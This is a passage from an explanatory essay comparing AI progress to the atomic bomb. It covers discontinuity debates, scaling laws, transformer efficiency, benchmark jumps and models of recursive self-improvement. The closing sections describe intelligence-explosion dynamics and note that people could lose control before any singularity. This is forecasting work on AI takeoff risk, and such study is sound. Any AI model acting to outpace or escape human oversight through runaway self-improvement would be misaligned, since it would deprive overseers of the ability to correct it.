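Bensinger answered that none of this would help the person in 1800 much. There might be an easy way to build the superbomb and a hard way that needed a great insight, but knowing which way people would take wouldn't help predict the size of the explosion. In his view, even a rough, uncertain calculation about the physics would be more useful than the fact that people overrated the first steam engine.

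Shah agreed with this reply. By then the two disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would involve anything comparable to totally new physics, and Shah guessed that it would not.

Their positions are easier to reconcile than the analogies suggest, because they address different questions. Bensinger is right that once somebody knows a bomb will use a new source of energy, the history of telescopes doesn't help predict its yield. But the person in 1800 learned about the new physics from an alien, and AI forecasters have no comparable information. The history of technology is evidence about how often such a new principle turns up.

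### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision Shah had in mind. It is simplest with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that evidence would be if a jump were coming than if it were not:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a jump is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if not)

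If the evidence is ten times as likely when a jump is coming as when one isn't, the odds of a jump rise from 1:19 (5%) to 10:19 (about 34%). If it is only twice as likely, they rise to 2:19 (about 10%).

The result also depends on the starting probability. In the table below, 1% is roughly the chance, on Sempere's figures, of a large, clear jump in any one decade, and 24% is his rate for big jumps at any time.

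| Starting probability | After evidence twice as likely if a jump is coming | After evidence ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 24% | 39% | 76% |

The ratios of two and ten are invented, and nobody in the exchange proposed them, but they help show where people disagree. Shah and Bensinger could both start at 5% and still end up far apart, because Shah thinks the known facts about AI are hardly more likely if AI is going to jump than if it isn't, while Bensinger thinks some of them are much more likely. Getting from 5% to an even chance takes a ratio of 19. A ratio of a thousand raises even a 1% starting point to 91%, and the customer in the bookshop is in a similar position.

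A striking fact can have a likelihood ratio of about one, in which case it shouldn't change the forecast. For example, neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, but that would be equally true whether AI were going to improve suddenly or gradually.

### AI's own record, or humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best guide to future progress in AI was past progress in AI, followed by progress in other large industries. He thought new inventions often improve in jumps, but usually while they are still too crude to matter much. By the time a technology is valuable, many people are working on it and have found most of the easy improvements. He therefore expected AI progress to become smoother as the field grew. He considered nuclear weapons "the outer limit of what looks plausible."

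The AI trends that AI Impacts measured support him, though there are only two. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest led much of the field to take up deep learning, didn't produce a jump that large either, although the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

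Go is a harder case for Christiano. He first estimated that DeepMind's programs had put Go about five or six years ahead of its trend. After Yudkowsky questioned his metric, Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating based on game results. DeepMind's strongest system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. After making some allowance for better hardware and ratings that were probably too generous, he revised his estimate to about ten years, just enough to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Christiano thought there were easy gains left to find because very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put serious effort into it.

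Christiano and Yudkowsky also made predictions that could test their views. Christiano recorded them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. If AI won gold by then, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning the odds in favour of his view over Christiano's would double.

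In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that this met the exact terms of the bet but thought it was close to a win for Yudkowsky. If it counts as a win, it is a real example of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two. It is weaker evidence about jumps, because AI can also beat a forecast by improving quickly but smoothly. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

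Yudkowsky complained that nobody had given him a rule for when to expect gradual progress, and he suspected that people chose which cases the rule covered after seeing how they had turned out. He compared AI with human evolution. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brains could also design nuclear reactors. He concluded that a fairly small change to a mind can bring a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

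Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that qualities nobody is aiming for often change abruptly, as the survey of trends also suggests, but that AI developers are aiming for usefulness and will add general abilities as soon as these help. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain did produce those abilities. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer, ends up only slightly more favourable to the idea of a very fast takeoff.

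Even Yudkowsky, who saw natural selection, humans and advanced AI as an obvious group, thought they differed too much and offered too little data to supply a base rate. The human case is evidence about how minds can be built, and its strength depends on what separates people from apes. AI Impacts points out that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, and less to individual intelligence. If a lone human without that inheritance would be only somewhat more capable than a chimpanzee, then much of the jump happened in culture, over many generations, and Yudkowsky's example is much weaker evidence of what a small change to a single AI system could do.

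## Does AI have anything like the discovery of fission?

Nobody has found anything in AI quite like fission, which gave bomb designers a source of energy millions of times richer than chemical explosives. The transformer comes closest, but its advantage over the previous design for language models grew gradually as developers trained larger models. Some researchers think a more basic discovery about intelligence is still to come.

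### The gap between chemistry and the nucleus

A chemical explosive gets its energy by rearranging the outer electrons of its atoms. Fission rearranges the protons and neutrons in the nucleus, which are held together by a much stronger force. A molecule of TNT releases about 11 electronvolts (a unit of energy) when it explodes. An atom of uranium-235, which weighs almost the same, releases about 200 million electronvolts when its nucleus splits.

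Grace collected figures for the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, less than wood (16) or fat (37), but it makes a better explosive because it releases its energy faster. The chemical fuel with the most energy on her list is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules. The nuclear source with the least is the radioactive decay of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at about 584,000, and uranium fission gives about 80.6 million. Nothing on the list falls in the roughly 4,000-fold gap between hydrogen fuel and tritium decay.

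No series of improvements to chemical explosives could have matched the atomic bomb's energy per kilogram. Even an explosive that released as much energy per kilogram as burning hydrogen would be only about 31 times as strong as TNT, while Fat Man was about 4,500 times as strong.

A jump of this size was physically possible, but engineers at first achieved very little of it. Fat Man's explosion corresponds to the complete fission of just over a kilogram of plutonium, in a bomb that weighed 4.6 tonnes. Because most of that weight didn't fission, the bomb released about a four-thousandth as much energy per kilogram as fissioning uranium does. Its score of 4,500 falls inside the gap between hydrogen and tritium, though later bombs scored far higher.

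The energy released by fission was also known years before anyone knew how to build a bomb. Meitner and Frisch calculated from the masses of the nuclei that each fission releases 200 million electronvolts. Grace suggests that the United States may have spent so heavily on the project partly because the size of the payoff could be estimated in advance.

An AI counterpart to fission would have to make possible a range of ability that existing methods could not reach however long people worked on them, with few levels in between. Shah meant something close to this when he said that "totally new physics" would change his estimate.

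### Scaling laws

The nearest thing AI has to a physical law is the scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute (computing power), data and model size. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the training compute and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to real models.

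In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found an α of 0.093 for small language models. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much. The compute used for notable models has multiplied by about 4.1 each year. At that rate, halving the avoidable loss would take a little over five years. An earlier study using different data found an α of 0.154, which would shorten the time to about three years.

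Scaling laws have something in common with the discovery of fission. Developers can use them to estimate how much a larger model will improve before they pay to train it, much as physicists could estimate the energy in uranium before anyone built a factory.

Models' abilities could also change suddenly even while their loss falls smoothly. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a good reason to expect surprises, but models may still have gained those abilities gradually, even if nobody predicted when they would appear.

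The case against treating scaling laws as AI's counterpart to fission is that their formula has no threshold or gap, and each increase in compute yields a little less improvement than the last. If AI capabilities do jump, the cause will probably be a new design with a different scaling curve.

### The transformer

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once.

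Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out how much this change and others had contributed to progress between 2012 and 2023. A 2024 study had estimated that a developer at the end of that period could reach the same loss with about 1/22,000 of the compute needed at the start.

The team first took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes since the LSTM reduced it by a factor of 7.9 together, while multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7.

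The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy level of loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the advantage was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023. Later refinements had no such effect, since a transformer without them improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

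The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and training data. A 2022 paper showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data they trained them on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, while everything else they counted produced only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied by the transformer's gain, these come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the better balance for 16%. The researchers conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

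This is the best evidence that AI advances through rare insights. It may even make the transformer a discontinuity by the standard of AI Impacts, which requires a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace. A gain of 2.6 times over eleven years is about 9% a year, and at that pace the 77-fold advantage of 2017 would have taken 50 years. Another factor of 6.5, the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, is unexplained. If it also came from small, steady improvements, the figure drops to 17 years, which is still above the threshold.

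But developers were also multiplying their compute by 4.1 each year, and about three years of that growth improved language models as much as the transformer did. The models' training efficiency therefore jumped sharply in 2017, but the jump in their overall performance was much smaller.

These figures are rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thousands of times fewer than a leading model has. The team also used a plain LSTM without later improvements to that design, so the real step in 2017 was probably smaller. When the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the measured gain.

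The timing also differs from the bomb's, because much of the transformer's advantage came from compute that developers added years later. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, shows how this can mislead people who measure progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers had changed only the amount of compute in those years, a common method of measurement would still credit them with a tenfold improvement in their algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests training this year's algorithms with last year's compute for a fairer comparison.

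A future discovery could bring more abrupt gains, though, if its advantage depends on scale as the transformer's does. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers would already have had the compute to exploit it and would have gained an advantage of about 352 times all at once.

### Small improvements and the pace they set

To count as sudden, a jump in AI capability has to exceed a much faster trend than the one the atomic bomb exceeded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale. It then uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability comes from compute alone, since the models within each family share one training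 recipe. It attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better software.

The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because the estimates for the three families differ (5, 4 and 20 times a year). At the central rate, software alone would raise the best models' capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total rise of 0.55.

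Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives software an even larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and he says outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

"Algorithmic progress" is a loose term for these gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines them as savings in compute from better algorithms or better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for a large share, though he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence.

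In an example from Byrnes, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. To explain this 600-fold saving, Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, tuning the software to the hardware by 2.5, and better data by 8. He stresses that he has never trained a language model. If his guess is about right, no single insight explains the saving, and much of it came from people choosing and preparing better text.

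Estimates of the overall pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, amount to about 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues' total works out to 2.1 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast developers cut the compute needed to reach an existing capability. It finds a rate of about 60 times a year in the data but forecasts about 20 times for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200.

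These estimates measure different things, but each implies how large a single gain would have to be to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

| Source | Gain in efficiency per year | Single gain equal to ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3 times | 14 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | about 1,700 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | about 60 million times |
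| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20 times | about 10 trillion times |

Uranium releases about 18 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. If Ho and colleagues are right, an equally large gain in AI's training efficiency would amount to only about nine years of progress. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives, but AI could change the world very abruptly without ever being that far ahead of its own trend.

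### A sharp fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The figures measure how well each model predicted a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, we would expect a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last.

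This falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though it looks like a jump. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.117, which would have taken about 5.3 years at the old rate. Subtracting the nine months leaves a gain of about four and a half years of progress, spread across several models instead of one.

The acceleration also followed a lull. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks the most natural explanation is that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that view, much of the acceleration was catching up, which AI Impacts' method doesn't count.

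Help from AI may also have contributed. Ord, who wrote about the development of the bomb, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

Loss also leaves out a large part of how models improve. Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a broad capability index as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

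Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before answering is another candidate for a single change that transformed AI. It accounted for much of o3's advantage. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units per year afterwards. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, and the acceleration they found began some months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined.

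The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both companies were adopting reasoning training at those times, each got one lasting increase in speed from it. Reasoning training would then be an important insight that made later progress faster but didn't put AI decades ahead in one step.

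### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

Individual tests can show much larger jumps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, on the same standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the score also depends on the software around the model.

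Broader measures moved much less. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the highest score by September 2026 as 166, for GPT-6 Astra, a rise of 12 points in ten months.

METR's researchers were puzzled that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend when this index and a second one, the MCI, had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

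The equation that Ho and colleagues use shows how steady progress can produce a leap on one test:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises. The score stays near zero while C is far below D, climbs quickly as C approaches D, and then levels off near 100%. A steadily improving model can therefore seem to make no progress for years and then master a test within months.

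Steady progress may not explain all of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, however. At the rate Ho and colleagues found for the period after April 2024, capability rises by about 0.46 units in eight months. For that to raise scores from 1% to 79%, the test's steepness would have to be about 13, which means that half a year of ordinary progress would take models from 10% to 90%. If ARC-AGI-3 is less steep, models must have improved faster at this kind of task than they did in general, perhaps because developers worked on it once the test was public.

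A benchmark can also fail to show an acceleration. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison drew on WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Its results fitted a single straight line, even though the other three measures showed progress speeding up. By contrast, someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 would have thought that AI had gone from helpless to capable in eight months.

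### A simple core of intelligence

The best candidate for an AI counterpart to fission is a discovery nobody has made yet. Byrnes argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, a way of learning that today's language models don't use. If he is right, someone may discover it and soon afterwards have a system far more capable than any before it.

The human brain is the main evidence that AI might have an equivalent of fission. It shows that general intelligence is physically possible, just as radioactivity showed that atoms held a great deal of energy long before anyone could release it at will. The brain may also depend on only a few basic principles. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the view that it runs one general learning algorithm, which different regions apply to different information. That view goes back to the neuroscientist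 Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple and uniform structure. If one algorithm can learn to see, speak and do mathematics, discovering it would give AI all those abilities at once.

Byrnes also uses the history of language models to argue that progress after such a discovery would be quick. He thinks researchers usually get close to the limit of an approach soon after they find it, though some people think a new approach needs many thousands of person-years of small improvements to become efficient. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. If the next approach also starts close to its limit, people won't have many years of gradual improvement in which to adjust.

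Byrnes expects the new approach to mature even faster than language models did, because it wouldn't rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to reach human level. Researchers could then test ideas in quick succession. He acknowledges that the analogy is not very strong evidence, and that other cases, such as progress in image recognition, might support the opposite conclusion.

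The psychologist Tooby (2023) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that evolution packed the brain with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". If he is right, building a comparable mind would require finding many separate mechanisms, and no single discovery would supply them all. The uniform look of the cortex doesn't rule this out, since similar tissue can hold different built-in programs.

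The transformer also only partly supports Byrnes's argument. It was a simple, general design, and later refinements to it were fairly minor, as he says, but it still took years of growing compute and better data to turn it into the models of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook an innovation that helps mainly at large scale, because it can look modest in a small experiment. Byrnes avoids this problem only if he is right that the new approach needs little compute, and nobody can test that until someone finds the approach.

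The brain is also weaker evidence than physicists had in 1939, when they could calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium would release. It shows only that human-level intelligence is possible, and gives no comparable figure for how much further a machine could go. A simple core might produce a mind far beyond any human one, or it might produce human-level ability with far fewer resources.

Any new approach would also have to compete with language models that keep improving. Chemical explosives had barely improved in the years before 1945, so even if the atomic bomb had taken longer to build, it would still have been thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A simple core that would have been an enormous leap over the language models of 2020 would be a smaller leap over those of 2026, and the leap will probably be smaller still if researchers take longer to find it.

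## Is there a critical mass for AI that improves itself?

There may be a critical mass for AI that improves itself, but nobody knows where it is. Physicists can calculate the point at which a pile of uranium starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. The closest equivalent in AI is the threshold at which each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Some rough estimates put AI research above that threshold, and others put it below. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but that could happen on either side of the threshold.

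### The pile under the stands

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a threshold is Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. He told its story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 blog post from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. He and Soares told it again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

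Enrico Fermi's team built the pile under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. It contained 330 tonnes of graphite, 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. The control rods were strips of wood covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out, but stray neutrons keep starting new ones, so the pile settles at a steady level of activity. A chain averages 1 + k + k² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − k) fissions, which is ten when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the sum has no limit and the activity keeps growing.

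Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, his team removed all but one of the control rods and pulled the last one about halfway out. The radiation rose and then levelled off where he had predicted, and it did the same after each further pull that morning. In the afternoon, he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would not level off. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

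Yudkowsky argues that someone without Fermi's theory would have expected a pile with 57 layers to behave much like one with 56. Raising k from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is a tiny change, but it makes the reaction keep growing instead of settling down.

In both versions, Yudkowsky says that the pile ran for 28 minutes. At two minutes per doubling, that is long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,384-fold increase, which matches the 16,000-fold increase that he and Soares give. But Richard Rhodes writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which Yudkowsky quotes, that Fermi ran the pile for four and a half minutes at half a watt. If Fermi held it at a steady level for those minutes, the activity could have grown for at most 23 and a half minutes, or about 3,400-fold. If it grew for only four and a half minutes, the increase was less than fivefold. The figure of 16,000 is therefore best read as a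 maximum, though the argument about thresholds works with any of these numbers.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The multiplication factor determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation of fissions takes. At a k of 1.0006, the number of generations needed to double is:

ln(2) ÷ ln(1.0006) ≈ 1,156

If 1,156 generations take two minutes, each lasts about 0.1 seconds. This is surprisingly slow, because most neutrons in a graphite pile take about a thousandth of a second to get from one fission to the next.

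A small minority of late neutrons explains the difference. When uranium-235 splits, it releases more than 99% of its neutrons almost instantly, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The other 0.65% or so are delayed neutrons. They come from the fragments of the split nucleus, which give them off about 13 seconds later on average. The average generation therefore takes roughly:

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

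This is close to the 0.1 seconds that the doubling time implies, and fewer than 1% of the neutrons account for nearly all of it.

Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone cannot keep the reaction going, so growth has to wait for the delayed ones and people have time to push a control rod back in. Above 1.0065, the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an unforeseen effect that pushes the Chicago pile from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can react. At 1.02, activity would double about every twentieth of a second.

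They describe this margin of 0.65% as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. The word "explodes" could mislead, because a generation of neutrons in an atomic bomb takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, roughly 100,000 times less than in a graphite pile. A runaway pile would melt, burn or burst long before it released as much energy as a bomb. They fear a fire and a radioactive exclusion zone in Chicago.

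A pile thus has one threshold for growth and a slightly higher one for growth too fast for people to react to. The distinction matters for AI because growth past the first threshold can still be slow. If each improvement in AI caused an average of 1.001 further improvements of the same size, and each round took six months, AI would be past the first threshold, but the rate of improvement would take almost 350 years to double.

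### A simple model of self-improvement

The usual model of self-improvement doesn't contain k. It uses a single measure of AI's ability, A, and assumes that the rate of improvement depends on A itself:

rate of improvement = c × A^r

Here c is a constant, and r determines how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

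Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 years | 75 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
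| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |

The threshold at r = 1 matters much less than a nuclear pile's threshold at k = 1. A thousandfold gain takes 20 years when r is 0.8 and about six when it is 1.2, and the time falls smoothly between those values. The difference becomes enormous only if growth continues for much longer, and real AI would presumably reach some limit first.

The two thresholds also concern different things. Neutrons in a pile above critical size multiply at a constant percentage rate, so in this model the pile has an r of exactly 1, however violent the reaction. AI with an r of 1.2 would raise its own percentage rate of growth, which a steadily supercritical pile never does.

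*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, explains how recent models apply r to AI research. A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of compute can do. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Two further quantities then determine r:

r = 1 + λ − β

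λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. It would be 1 if twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, but it is lower in practice because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

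This version of the model assumes that AI can do all the research and that the supply of compute stays fixed. In it, AI comes to need less compute to run but does not become more intelligent. Automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter, so the paper treats this version as something like a lower bound.

### Which side of 1?

Nobody can measure r directly, but past progress gives a rough idea of it. For years, AI companies have hired more researchers and given them more compute, and the efficiency of their software has kept improving. The more staff and compute they had to add to get a given improvement, the faster ideas must have become harder to find, and the higher β is.

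The calculation needs a rule for combining researchers and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that rule λ is 0.55, because extra researchers share the same compute.

Suppose that the number of researchers doubled each year and that compute for experiments grew 4.1-fold, as fast as the compute used to train notable models. The combined input would then have grown about 2.8-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of that figure by the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency gives β. The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress lead to very different answers:

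| Estimate of progress | Gain in efficiency per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.1 times | 1.37 | 0.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (forecast) | 20 times | 0.34 | 1.2 |

The assumption about hiring is invented, and changing it changes r. The sixfold estimate would give an r of 1.07 if staff numbers grew by half each year, and 0.86 if they tripled each year. Ho and colleagues' own range, from no improvement to fiftyfold, would allow almost any r from far below 1 to about 1.3. The method also treats a saving in training compute as an equal proportional saving in the compute needed to run AI, which may not be true.

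So the evidence doesn't show whether AI research could sustain an accelerating loop without more compute. It does give some reason to doubt very high values of r, since even the fastest of these estimates implies an r only a little above 1. A better estimate would help, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it couldn't settle whether growth reaches a singularity, because that depends on how growth behaves throughout, and r may change along the way. Measuring an r above 1 over some range is therefore only weak evidence for an explosion.

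Whether AI progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Researchers who disagree about whether AI is accelerating may just be using different scales.

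### The time each round takes

The same paper's main objection is that the simple model treats improvement as continuous. In reality, someone or something has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. The paper calls the time each round takes the "generation time", by analogy with nuclear reactions and the spread of disease.

Once the model includes a generation time, a singularity becomes much harder to reach. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite at any particular date. That would require the rounds to shrink fast enough that their total time stayed finite. This would happen if each round took half as long as the one before, but not if the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because the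 sum of that series grows without limit.

Rounds of AI research vary widely in length. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. The paper predicts that the quickest rounds will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold around the same model will probably get somewhat better and then stop improving.

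AI may therefore have a counterpart to delayed neutrons. Progress now has to wait for large training runs and for people to decide what to do next, just as a controlled reactor has to wait for its slowest neutrons. AI would reach the counterpart to the second threshold when the quick rounds could sustain progress without the slow ones. If the paper's claim about scaffolds is right, AI has not reached that point, and companies would have to automate and shorten much more of the process to get there.

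The paper suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate human researchers can manage. It would speed up as AI took over the work and shortened each round of improvement, then settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could not get any shorter. Eventually it would level off at some limit. People could lose control well before any singularity, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

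### How research differs from a chain reaction

The arrangement of uranium, graphite and control rods in a nuclear pile sets k. When k is above 1, the neutrons multiply, but their growing number doesn't change the arrangement, so Fermi could set k at 1.0006 and keep it there.

The simple model of AI has only one variable, A, which measures how good the AI is and also determines how quickly it improves, as if the neutrons could rebuild the pile. This could make AI much harder to hold at a safe level, because every improvement would change the speed of the next. Fire may be a closer comparison, since burning produces heat, which spreads the fire. But an AI's progress can also slow its later progress, if the remaining ideas become hard enough to find.

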